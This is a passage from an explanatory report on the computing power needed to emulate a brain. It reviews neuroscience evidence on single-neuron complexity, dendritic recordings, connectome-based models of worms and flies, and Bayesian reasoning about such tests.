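This argument applies to every general claim in science, so it shows less about brains than it seems to. No finite set of measurements proves that energy is always conserved, but physicists have good reason to believe it. Neuroscientists can also study the mechanisms inside the brain. If models built from computable physical laws kept predicting what neurons do, that would be evidence, though not proof, that brains are computable.

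### Showing that a cost is enough

A working program shows that the computing power it uses is enough for a task, but the task might need less. To show that a task needs 10^15 FLOP/s, someone would have to rule out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith calls this "an asymmetry present throughout the report". The failure of a model that uses less computing power is only weak evidence that the task needs more, since the model may have had the right equations but the wrong parameter values.

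Only a mathematical proof could rule out all more efficient programs, and Aaronson doubts that anyone could produce such a proof at present. Even for P ≠ NP, researchers have found three formal barriers, each excluding a large class of proof techniques.

Experiments can therefore lower the highest reasonable estimate of the computing power required much more easily than they can raise the lowest. In practice, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the brain's biological complexity and ask for evidence that a simplification keeps everything important. Either side can keep asking for more evidence for a long time. Carlsmith separates how neuroscientists should work from how someone should judge what is likely now. Neuroscientists may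 be wise to keep every detail until they have a reason to drop one, but that doesn't make it likely that every detail matters.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

There are obstacles besides a shortage of data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that engineers understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip, traced every connection and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

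| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including those that hold the chip's state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped one or two | No transistor is specialised for a game; each helps with simple functions such as addition |
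| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong relationships for a few transistors | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlating the activity of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong ones across the group | The simple interactions that produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differed by region and resembled those of brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
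| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's activity | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator | The accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall* |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | How the chip uses these signals to carry out instructions |

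The removals show most clearly how such data can mislead. *Donkey Kong* happened to depend on an adder, or some similar part, in a way that the other two games didn't. A neuroscientist who found that damage to that spot stopped only *Donkey Kong* might wrongly conclude that the spot was responsible for the game.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. Their simulator was too slow to run the games for long, so they studied the chip only while the games were starting up. They also think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. In other respects the chip was much easier to study than a brain, because it behaves the same way every time and they could record all of it.

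The study is a serious problem for anyone who expects large recordings to explain how a brain works. It is less of a problem for the premise, because the simulated chip ran the games. The simulation's makers needed the wiring diagram and an accurate description of how a transistor responds to its inputs, but none of the seven analyses. A brain emulation could likewise run without anyone understanding it. Neuroscientists, however, have no equally good description of a neuron, which is partly random, has far more inputs than a transistor and belongs to one of hundreds of types.

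### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Even a perfect match between a model and a recording may not identify the mechanism. For example, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a lobster's stomach circuit using a model with three neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

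About 4 million of these, or 20%, produced bursts of activity in the right order. The team then applied a stricter standard, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between them, were all within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. In total, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2%. They included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the greatest strength tested. When the researchers picked one of these circuits and looked for others within 10% of it on all 15 features, they found hundreds.

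A recording of the rhythm therefore couldn't show which of these circuits had produced it. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, a commentary on the study, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. But Prinz and colleagues cite measurements of real neurons in which the number of ion channels of a given type differed severalfold between animals, even in the same identifiable neuron. More recent simulations, in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also produced similar rhythms from very different circuits. Seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed range.

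Prinz and colleagues suggest that extra tests would narrow the possibilities. The real circuit changes its rhythm when certain chemicals reach it, so a correct model should change in the same way. Such tests would help, but later simulations of this kind still left circuits that differed widely in some parameters.

This result makes it harder to discover how a particular brain works, but it is mildly encouraging for the premise. If hundreds of thousands of circuits can do the job, a program that only has to do the job doesn't need exact values for every synapse. It may still need the right combination of values, since almost 98% of the simulated circuits failed. Someone who measured each synapse in a different animal and combined the averages might well get a circuit that fails.

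### Testing a mechanism instead of the premise

Neuroscientists can reply that they could start by testing a narrower claim than the whole premise, for example that a model with point neurons and a measured wiring diagram captures how one circuit responds to moving patterns. They would first fix the level of detail, so that nobody could rescue a failing model by adding dendrites or chemistry afterwards. They would then build the model from one set of data and use it to predict something different, such as the response to a new stimulus, the effect of silencing a group of cells, or what changes when the animal learns.

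Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, show why the new conditions matter. They worked with a simulated zebrafish larva that turns to follow moving stripes, so they knew the true circuit. A search program used a language model to write and revise hundreds of candidate models of the larva's 36 neural units. The researchers used data from three patterns of movement to build and test the models, and held back a fourth.

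On new data from the three familiar patterns, the best model's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of established forecasting methods, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth pattern. It also got the mechanism wrong, because it gave little weight to the connections that bring visual signals into one group of cells and relied instead on links within the group, which don't exist in the true circuit.

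The researchers then ran the search again with information about the circuit's organisation, including which connections existed but not their strengths. The best model from this search did well on the fourth pattern. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths, and its error in describing the connections was more than 30 times smaller. This is good evidence that a wiring diagram combined with a test on new stimuli can identify a mechanism. But the task was easier than it would be in a living fish, because the researchers could observe every unit without noise.

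### What to settle before the test

Researchers should choose the measure of error before they see the results, because different measures can favour different models. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced brain recordings with the activity of artificial networks whose design they knew, then checked whether common methods of comparison identified the right design. One method predicts each unit's activity from a weighted sum of the activity of a candidate network's units. For some layers, it ranked a network with feedback connections above the correct design, which had none. Another method, which compares overall patterns of activity, ranked the correct design first in the same test, though sometimes only narrowly.

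A fair test also needs a ceiling, which is the highest score any model could reach. An animal's neurons respond slightly differently each time it sees the same thing, so even a perfect model cannot predict every response exactly. If the responses to two showings of a stimulus have a correlation of 0.64, and the variation between them is random, the best possible model will have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with a single response. A model that reaches 0.72 has achieved 90% of that maximum. Without the ceiling, critics could take the whole gap between 0.72 and 1 as evidence of a missing mechanism, although most of it is due to noise.

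The test must give models the same inputs the animal receives. When Lueckmann and colleagues removed the visual input from the true circuit, it predicted activity less accurately than a crude forecast that activity would stay the same. A competition that gave models only past activity would have rejected the true circuit.

The researchers should also say in advance which stimuli and interventions they are holding back for testing and what score would count as failure. If the model controls a body, they need to check how much of the behaviour comes from the body. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that many people took to be an uploaded brain. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body already contained routines for walking and grooming, so even random signals might have produced fly-like behaviour. Replacing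 the brain model with random signals would be a simple way to test this.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, also wants a model's internal activity to match the animal's. This requirement is reasonable for an emulation but too strict for a claim about task performance.

### How much a fly could tell us about people

Suppose a point-neuron model of a fly's brain passes a test like this. How much that should change our minds about humans depends on how likely the success would have been under each hypothesis. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply the probability we gave each hypothesis beforehand by the probability of the result if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the products so that they add up to 100%.

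Someone might start with a 50% probability that simple neuron models are enough to match a human brain, 40% that a program could match it but would need far more computation, and 10% that no program could. These numbers and the ones that follow are only illustrations. If point neurons are enough for a fly, we assume the model has an 80% chance of passing the test, since errors in the data could make it fail. If they aren't enough, we assume it still has a 10% chance of passing, perhaps because the test was too easy.

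If whatever is true of flies were always true of humans, the low-cost hypothesis would get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, the high-cost one 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the non-computable one 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives 89%, 9% and 2%.

But a fly's brain could be simple even if a human's is not. Say there is a 90% chance that point neurons are enough for a fly if they are enough for a human, and a 60% chance if they aren't. The model's chance of passing is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 under the low-cost hypothesis and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 under each of the others. The success is now only slightly more likely if human brains are cheap to run, so it changes much less:

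| Hypothesis about humans | Before the test | After success, if flies and humans always match | After success, with weaker transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 50% | 89% | 58% |
| High cost | 40% | 9% | 33% |
| Non-computable | 10% | 2% | 8% |

There are good reasons to expect weak transfer from animals to humans. Carlsmith notes that results from laboratory animals may not apply to humans, and that the tasks researchers can give animals are usually very simple. Mammals also differ from one another. *Biophysical modeling of thalamocortical circuit dynamics* compares rodent-like and primate-like versions of a model of the circuits linking the thalamus and the cortex. Travelling waves were more prominent in the rodent-like version, and cortical activity was more synchronous in the primate-like one.

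How much a successful fly simulation counts against the non-computable hypothesis depends on where the non-computable process is supposed to happen. If it happens only in human mathematical understanding, the fly result is almost irrelevant. If it happens in microtubules, which flies also have, simple neuron models are less likely to be enough for a fly. If that chance is 20% rather than 60%, a success would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 10% to 4%.

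With the original 60% figure, a failure would lower the probability of the low-cost hypothesis from 50% to 36%, assuming the data are good enough for a correct model to pass 80% of the time. If a correct model would pass only 30% of the time, a failure would lower the probability only to 48%. Early failures with incomplete data are therefore weak evidence that brains need more detailed models.

### Testing the cost without neuroscience

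A machine that matched human performance would test the cost claim much more directly than brain data can. Its owners could measure the operations, memory, bandwidth and energy it used, and those amounts would be enough for the tasks it performed. Nobody would have to decide how much a dendrite computes or how closely a fly's brain resembles a person's.

The tasks would have to be new to the machine, cover a wide range of human abilities and have the same time limits people get. Carlsmith suggests, for example, solving newly written problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. People also learn on the job, so some tasks should last for weeks and require skills the machine didn't have at the start.

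Success would show that those tasks are computable at a bounded cost. It would also show that people could find a program that does this, which Kalai's variant of Aaronson's speculation denies. But it wouldn't show that neurons are simple or that anyone could emulate a particular brain, because the machine might work differently from a brain. If today's machines failed, a better program might still succeed on the same hardware.

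Penrose could accept such a result and still deny that the machine understood anything. In *Shadows of the Mind*, he allows that a computer with no understanding might produce the right mathematical output by luck, though the odds against it are enormous. Aaronson replies that by allowing this, Penrose gives up on finding a task that people can do and computers can't, and appeals instead to what happens inside the machine. Luck would also poorly explain a machine that kept succeeding on problems nobody had seen before.

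## How much a single neuron computes

A budget of 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole brain leaves about 10,000 FLOP/s for each of its roughly 10^11 neurons. That is plenty if a neuron only adds up weighted inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. It may be far too little if each neuron is a network in itself, as Dettmers argued. Carlsmith's mechanistic range is equivalent to 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron, while an estimate based on imitating a single cell is 10 billion FLOP/s.

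A threshold unit, which fires when the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough, can be set to fire when either of two inputs is active, or only when both are. It cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which means firing when exactly one is active, because if each input is strong enough to pass the threshold alone, the two together will pass it as well. A network with an intermediate layer can compute XOR, and so might a neuron whose dendrites transform their inputs before the cell body adds them up.

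### A deep network that imitates one cell

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. Their neuron was a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They trained networks to predict the simulated cell's output from its incoming spikes, and found that a network needed five to eight layers to do so accurately.

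Most of that depth came from NMDA receptors. Magnesium ions block the receptor's channel while the surrounding membrane is at rest, and the block lifts when other nearby synapses have raised the voltage. The effect of one input therefore depends on activity at nearby synapses, which a weighted sum cannot express. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate it.

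Carlsmith's figure of 10^21 FLOP/s for a brain made of such networks implies about 10 million operations per neuron for every millisecond of activity:

10^7 FLOP per millisecond × 1,000 milliseconds × 10^11 neurons = 10^21 FLOP/s.

This estimate assumes that every neuron takes as much computation to simulate as a large pyramidal cell, but correcting for that doesn't change much. If only the roughly 2×10^10 neurons of the cortex needed a deep network to simulate them, the total would be 2×10^20 FLOP/s, still 2,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

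A more serious problem is that the size of the imitating network may be a poor measure of the size of the computation, because the network starts with no information about dendrites and has to build their effects from generic parts. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, uses an artificial example to show that a model with the right structure can be much smaller than one without it. The task was to predict a quantity that depended mostly on the products of three pairs of inputs. A model with three small nonlinear units, each reading the right pair, had an average squared error of 0.0309. The error rose to 0.0393 when Dehghani shuffled which inputs went to which unit, and was 0.0437 without any nonlinear units. A network of generic nonlinear features needed about 40 of them to match the three well-placed units. Dehghani chose those features at random and trained only the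 final weights, so a fully trained network might need fewer.

Several groups have looked for compact descriptions of this kind. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, fitted interpretable models to the way pyramidal cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, turn input spikes into a voltage at the cell body. The best model combined two architectures in parallel, whereas earlier models had allowed each input only one contribution to the response. Dehghani also mentions a 2019 model that adds a correction to a point neuron for pairs of inputs, based on where and when they arrive. It captures part of what dendrites do, but its developers tested it only below the firing threshold.

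A program can also treat a neuron as a network without using a deep one, by giving each branch its own simple unit. Suppose a neuron has 100 branches. The work of handling incoming spikes hardly changes, because each spike still arrives at one synapse on one branch. What grows a hundredfold is the work of updating the units, for which Carlsmith gives figures for several standard models:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
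|---|---|---|
| One Izhikevich unit | 10^4 | 10^15 |
| 100 branches, each an Izhikevich unit | 10^6 | 10^17 |
| 100 branches, each a Hodgkin-Huxley unit | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Deep network imitating a pyramidal cell | 10^10 | 10^21 |

The two middle rows are illustrations, since nobody has shown that 100 units of either kind would reproduce a pyramidal cell. But they show that treating a neuron as a network could raise the estimate by a factor of a hundred or of a million, depending on how much each branch computes. The figure of 10^21 is probably enough to reproduce the firing of such cells, but much less might also be enough.

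### What a model cell can learn to do

Two papers from 2026 extend the imitation method. In *What can a neuron compute*, Aizenbud, Beniaguev and colleagues (2026) use the imitating network to train the detailed cell model. Their method, TwinProp, uses the network to work out how a small change in a synapse's strength or position would alter the cell's output. It then adjusts the synapses step by step to improve the cell's performance on a task, much as engineers train artificial networks.

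After this training, a model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell classified images and sounds much better than a weighted sum with a threshold or a standard point neuron. It also learned XOR and ten-bit parity, which is whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. Parity is a hard test because changing any one input reverses the answer. Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA mechanism or collapsed the dendrites.

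This is good evidence that a cell with these properties could compute functions a point neuron cannot, but weaker evidence that real cells do so. The optimiser could move synapses to where they were most useful, whereas a living neuron would have to find a good arrangement through growth and learning. Dehghani similarly treats the results as demonstrations in a model, not as evidence of what neurons do in a living brain.

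A task that is difficult for one neuron may still take a program little computation. A processor can find the parity of ten bits with nine XOR operations. If pyramidal cells mostly solved problems like this, a programmer who knew which problem each cell was solving could write a program that did the same work with very little computation. The figure of 10 million operations per millisecond is for copying the cell's behaviour without knowing its function.

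The other paper compares neurons from different species. *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, a Hebrew University press release on AlphaGalileo, says that Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues measured how hard it is for an artificial network to learn each neuron's input-output behaviour. They found that human cortical neurons were significantly more complex than those of other mammals, and attribute the difference to richly branching dendrites and distinctive electrical properties. This work also relied on computer models of cells. If the result is right, estimates based on rat neurons understate the computation needed to imitate human ones.

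The researchers treat difficulty of imitation as a measure of computational power, but a cell might be hard to imitate because its output depends sensitively on details that don't matter to the rest of the brain. In that case, a program could leave out much of the extra complexity. We also can't tell from the finding whether complex neurons are what makes people intelligent, which is the possibility the press release emphasises.

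### Recordings from living mice

For about 30 years, the evidence that dendrites compute came mostly from cultured neurons and slices of brain tissue, where dendrites may behave differently than in a living animal. In July 2026, *Science* published recordings from live mice in *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Noguchi, Terada and colleagues, 2026). Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* presented the recordings as the first direct evidence in animals that one neuron can contain many processors. The researchers used fast three-dimensional imaging to track voltage along the dendrites and in the cell bodies of neurons in CA3, another part of the hippocampus, while the mice explored virtual environments for water rewards. The neurons were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular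 location.

In familiar surroundings, the dendrites' activity mostly matched the cell body's, but the two differed when the researchers moved the reward or put the mice in an entirely new environment. UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026) reports that the cell bodies adjusted quickly to the moved reward, while some dendrites kept their old pattern of activity. In the new environment, some dendrites took up a new pattern first, and the cell body adopted it after repeated visits. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, adds that dendrites near the cell body followed the moved reward faster than distant ones, while the distant ones led in the new environment. Dendrites that had been active together during navigation also stayed coordinated while the mice rested.

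These results make it hard to maintain that a CA3 neuron's state can be known from the cell body's voltage alone. They don't show how much the dendrites compute, because a branch can differ from the cell body simply by receiving different signals. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Mesa that CA3 neurons are so densely interconnected that some of the apparent independence could come from the surrounding network. If other cells had already learned the new environment, a distant dendrite might only be relaying their signals.

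The dendrites were also most independent when the mice had something to learn. The study's senior author, Attila Losonczy, suggests that dendrites may store memories locally. If so, a program would need to store and update a separate state for each branch. This would affect how much computation learning requires, which is one of the largest uncertainties in Carlsmith's estimate. The calculations above with 100 units per cell include a separate voltage for each branch, but not whatever chemical changes would store the memory.

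If branches were separate processors, their voltages ought to differ, but a study of the cortex found that they were correlated. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded the cell body and several dendrites simultaneously in pyramidal neurons near the surface of the mouse cortex. For dendrites more than 300 micrometres apart, the correlation between voltage changes below the firing threshold was 0.73 in anaesthetised mice and 0.50 in quietly awake ones. Imaging noise would have limited these correlations to about 0.94 and 0.85 even if the voltages had been identical.

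In awake mice, brief spikes confined to a single branch occurred about three times a minute, and none of them set off a spike at the cell body. Wong-Campos and colleagues conclude that the upper dendrites of these cells behave largely as one electrical compartment. They think the dendrites may matter more for learning, because how well a spike travels back from the cell body into the branches depends on the cell's recent firing.

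That conclusion fits the anaesthetised animals better than the awake ones, whose correlation was well below its ceiling. The awake mice were also resting, and Noguchi and colleagues saw activity in the dendrites diverge from activity in the cell body mainly when a task changed. When Wong-Campos and colleagues used light to stimulate one branch weakly, the response stayed mostly in that branch. So branches can hold different voltages, and their voltages may usually be similar because the branches usually receive similar input.

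The two studies also looked at different kinds of cell. Noguchi and colleagues studied CA3 cells, in which Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026) found several kinds of dendritic calcium spike associated with changes in activity during navigation (*Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*). A single number of processors per neuron is unlikely to be right for the whole brain.

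### Predicting a neuron from its neighbours

The best evidence that neurons are simple comes from *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* by the physicist Christopher Lynn (2025), who ignored the inside of the cell. Lynn accepts that dendrites can let a cell compute functions like XOR, citing experiments on human cortical neurons among others, but asks how much of what neurons actually do requires such functions.

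He divided recordings into short windows and marked each neuron as active or silent in each one. For a chosen neuron, he then built a model that reproduces how often it is active together with each of its inputs separately, and is otherwise as random as possible. Such a model must take the form

P(active) = σ(*b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if input *i* is active and 0 if not, *w*ᵢ is its weight, *b* is a constant, and σ is a smooth version of a threshold. This is a standard unit of an artificial neural network. It reproduces AND and OR well but captures nothing at all of XOR, so it is a reasonable test of whether a neuron's activity depends on combinations of inputs.

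Entropy measures how uncertain we are about whether the neuron will be active. If *S*₀ is the entropy when we know nothing about the inputs and *S*₁ is the entropy that remains under the model, the model explains a share (*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀ of the uncertainty. Lynn added inputs one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the uncertainty most. He stopped when the model could predict how often the neuron was active together with each of the remaining inputs.

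| Recording | Neurons recorded | Time window | Inputs needed (median) | Entropy explained (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 0.03 s | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 0.67 s | 108 | 91% |
| *C. elegans*, nearly the whole brain | 128 | 0.59 s | 5 | 62% |
| Salamander retina | 160 | 0.02 s | 100 | about 30% |

The models also predicted things Lynn hadn't fitted them to. In the hippocampus they predicted, to within experimental error, 99.85% of the rates at which a neuron and two others were active together. Overfitting doesn't seem to explain this. When he held back a tenth of the data, errors in the mouse recordings rose sharply only if he kept adding inputs past the stopping point.

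One could use this result to estimate the computing power needed to run a brain. Modeling a hippocampal neuron with 214 inputs would take one multiplication and one addition per input about 30 times a second, or some 13,000 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total would be 1.3×10^15 FLOP/s, very close to Carlsmith's central figure.

But the calculation would be a mistake, because the model cannot run by itself. It predicts one neuron's activity from the activity of others in the same window, which someone has to supply. The "inputs" are the recorded cells that best predict the neuron's activity, and Lynn doesn't know which of them have synapses onto it. Some may instead receive signals from it or respond to the same things. Within two-thirds of a second, signals can pass back and forth through many cells.

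The mouse and worm recordings also measured calcium, which tracks a cell's electrical activity indirectly. The retinal recording detected electrical spikes directly and gave the lowest share, but Lynn points out that those cells get most of their information from light receptors, which were not recorded.

### What a coarse measurement can hide

Dehghani's paper is partly a reply to Lynn. Its title refers to Benoit Mandelbrot's observation that the measured length of a coastline depends on the ruler's length, because a long ruler skips the small bays. Dehghani argues that whether a neuron looks simple likewise depends on how finely we observe it.

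His main example is an imaginary neuron with two branches and three inputs on each. Every input is on or off with equal probability, and the chance that the neuron fires is

P(fires) = 0.06 + 0.40(*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₄*x*₅*x*₆).

A branch contributes only if all three of its inputs are on, a crude version of what NMDA receptors do. There are only 64 input combinations, so Dehghani could calculate everything exactly.

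An observer who sees all six inputs can get 0.157 bits of information about whether the neuron fires. A model that treats each input separately captures 55.0% of this, and the rest depends on combinations of inputs. A second observer sees only a total for each branch, capped at two, so two active inputs look the same as three, although only three make the branch contribute. A third observer sees only the average of these two totals, as if recording only at the cell body.

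| What the observer sees | Information about firing | Share captured with one weight per variable | Share captured with a separate weight for every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six inputs | 0.157 bits | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Two branch totals | 0.029 bits | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| One average | 0.024 bits | 98.9% | 100% |

The simple model goes from capturing about half of the available information to capturing nearly all of it, even though the neuron's rule never changes, because the measurement has discarded 85% of the information, including almost everything that depended on combinations. Dehghani uses the term "denominator trap" for the mistake of taking a high share as a sign of a simple mechanism without checking how much information is left. If the measurement's average gives the branches weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equal ones, the simple model's share drops from 98.9% to 78.4%.

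The example is correct, but it doesn't explain Lynn's result. Lynn reported a share of the neuron's total entropy, not a share of the information that survived the measurement. In Dehghani's example, the share of total entropy falls from 13.6% to 3.7% as the observer sees less, whereas it was about 90% in Lynn's mouse recordings. Dehghani acknowledges the difference and says that his figures are not a model of those recordings. He also derives a limit that supports Lynn's conclusion. If the simple model already explains 90% of the entropy, then knowing what the dendrites were doing could explain at most the other 10%, as long as we are predicting the same active-or-silent output in the same conditions.

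His better argument is that other neurons may already have done the difficult computation. Imagine a neuron whose output depends only on whether two inputs agree. A weighted sum of those inputs explains none of its activity. But suppose the recording includes another cell that signals whether the inputs agree. With the strength of dependence Dehghani uses, a model with that cell as its only input would explain 82% of the neuron's entropy, and the share approaches 100% as the dependence gets stronger. Someone who fitted Lynn's model would find a single direct dependence, even though the neuron combines its inputs in a way no weighted sum can.

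Lynn's results make this more plausible. He could randomly remove nearly 90% of a neuron's inputs from his fitted models with almost no loss of information, which means that many cells carry much the same signals. A method that searches more than a thousand such cells for the best predictors could easily pick ones that reflect the result of a neuron's computation instead of providing its inputs.

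Dehghani also describes a 2026 study in which Safaai and Sabatini reanalyzed hippocampal recordings. They kept each neuron's responses the same but changed how much weight the analysis gave to different combinations of inputs. When combinations were weighted by how often they occurred in the recording, direct effects accounted for a median of 75% of the model's explanatory power. With balanced weights, this fell to 46%. So part of the apparent simplicity arises because some combinations of inputs are rare.

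Lynn's result is therefore good evidence that a mouse neuron's activity, measured coarsely, can mostly be predicted from its neighbours' activity, but weak evidence about how much the neuron computes. Dehghani shows that complicated neurons could produce such data, but doesn't show that they did.

### Experiments that could decide

Dehghani proposes keeping the output fixed and testing how much better we can predict it with finer measurements. Researchers would need to record a neuron's spikes, its actual synaptic inputs and the voltages on its branches in a behaving animal. If a weighted sum of the inputs predicts the spikes as well as a model that also uses the pattern across branches, a point neuron is adequate under those conditions. Recording the actual inputs would also keep the analysis from relying on computation already done by another cell.

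Researchers could make the test stricter by stimulating chosen synapses. They would first measure the effect of each synapse alone. Then they would activate a group of synapses together on one branch and, separately, a group with matching individual effects spread over many branches. The two groups should produce the same response if the neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but different responses if NMDA receptors matter as much as they do in the simulated cells.

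Researchers could inhibit particular dendritic branches of CA3 neurons while a mouse explores a new environment. If the cell body then took longer to adopt its new pattern, the branches were probably leading it. If nothing changed, Girardeau's suspicion that the dendrites reflect the surrounding network would look more likely.

None of these tests would show how many FLOP/s a brain requires. For that, researchers would need to know how many point neurons can replace one branching neuron. They could train a network of detailed cells to perform a task, replace each cell with a group of point neurons, and measure how large the groups must be to restore performance. If about ten point neurons were enough, branches would raise the compute needed to run a brain roughly tenfold. If it took many thousands, estimates near 10^21 FLOP/s would be much easier to defend. TwinProp offers a way to train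 the detailed cells, although *What can a neuron compute* applies it only to single neurons.

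## Whether a wiring diagram and simple neuron models predict activity and behaviour

If dendrites usually add little to what a neuron does, a model with one simple unit per neuron, connected as the real cells are, should predict how a nervous system responds. Researchers have tried this on a worm with 302 neurons and on the fruit fly. In larger animals, where they don't have a complete wiring diagram, they have mostly fitted models to recordings.

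The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if its outputs match the brain's, and an emulation only if it also reproduces the brain's causal dynamics at the chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but its answer to a question about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary would probably be made up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

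A simulation in this sense is enough to perform a task. But we would learn more about brains from a successful emulation, because it would show that a program can leave out everything below the chosen level of detail.

### The worm

*C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to model, since biologists have had its connectome for 40 years. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, combines the connectome with models of ion channels and a simulated body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its worm can crawl, but it can't yet navigate by smell or temperature, or learn. The model's neurons control the body but get no feedback from it. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, adds basic sensing and reproduces a real worm's zigzag path.

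Progress has been slow because the project has lacked measurements, not computing power. By Carlsmith's figures, simulating the worm's 302 neurons with detailed Hodgkin-Huxley models would take about 4×10^8 FLOP/s, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a V100 graphics processor delivers. But biologists have recorded the electrical behaviour of only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's developers had to infer the rest from other species. A connectome also leaves out how strongly each synapse acts and often whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell.

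Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread through the worm's head. They engineered worms in which light could activate any neuron while a fluorescent marker showed which others became active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds in 113 worms, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs. In 1,310 of those pairs, about 6%, stimulating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

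Randi and colleagues then compared these measurements with a model based on the connectome. The model took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene expression, and it followed signals along every path, direct or indirect. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly, but the model's *R*² for the sizes of all the responses was below zero. This means its predictions were worse than using the average response for every pair, which requires no information about the wiring.

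The assumed strengths and signs of the connections may have been wrong even if the wiring was right. To check, the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, using only connections in the connectome. The agreement improved but remained poor. One reason is that worm neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse.

Randi and colleagues also recorded spontaneous activity (activity without stimulation) in other worms and tried to predict which neurons would be active together. Synapse counts alone gave the worst predictions, the connectome model's were somewhat better, and those from a simulation based on the measured responses were best.

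These experiments have weaknesses. The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and the researchers immobilised them for the recordings. The connectome model may also have failed because of its assumptions about timing. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on any model. Many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no response, while the neuron RID strongly affected cells to which it has only weak and indirect connections.

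More recent models have not closed the gap between predicted and recorded activity. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* sorts neurons into groups using a simulation based on the connectome. It reports that these groups differ from the six communities other researchers found in Randi's data, but the two sets can't be compared directly because they don't contain the same neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core set of neurons that control movement. Its simulated neurons for crawling forward settle at higher activity than those for reversing, a bias that earlier work also found in the worm's network.

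Models with no connectome can still forecast a worm's neural activity for a short time. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Quilee Simeon and others, who trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The networks had no sensory input and produced no behaviour, so they simulated recorded activity rather than emulating a worm.

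### A fly that tastes sugar

The fruit fly's brain is hundreds of times larger than the worm's nervous system, but simple models have done better with it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model with 127,400 point neurons and about 50 million synapses from a connectome of the adult fly. Two equations describe each neuron's voltage *v* and the input *g* it receives from other cells:

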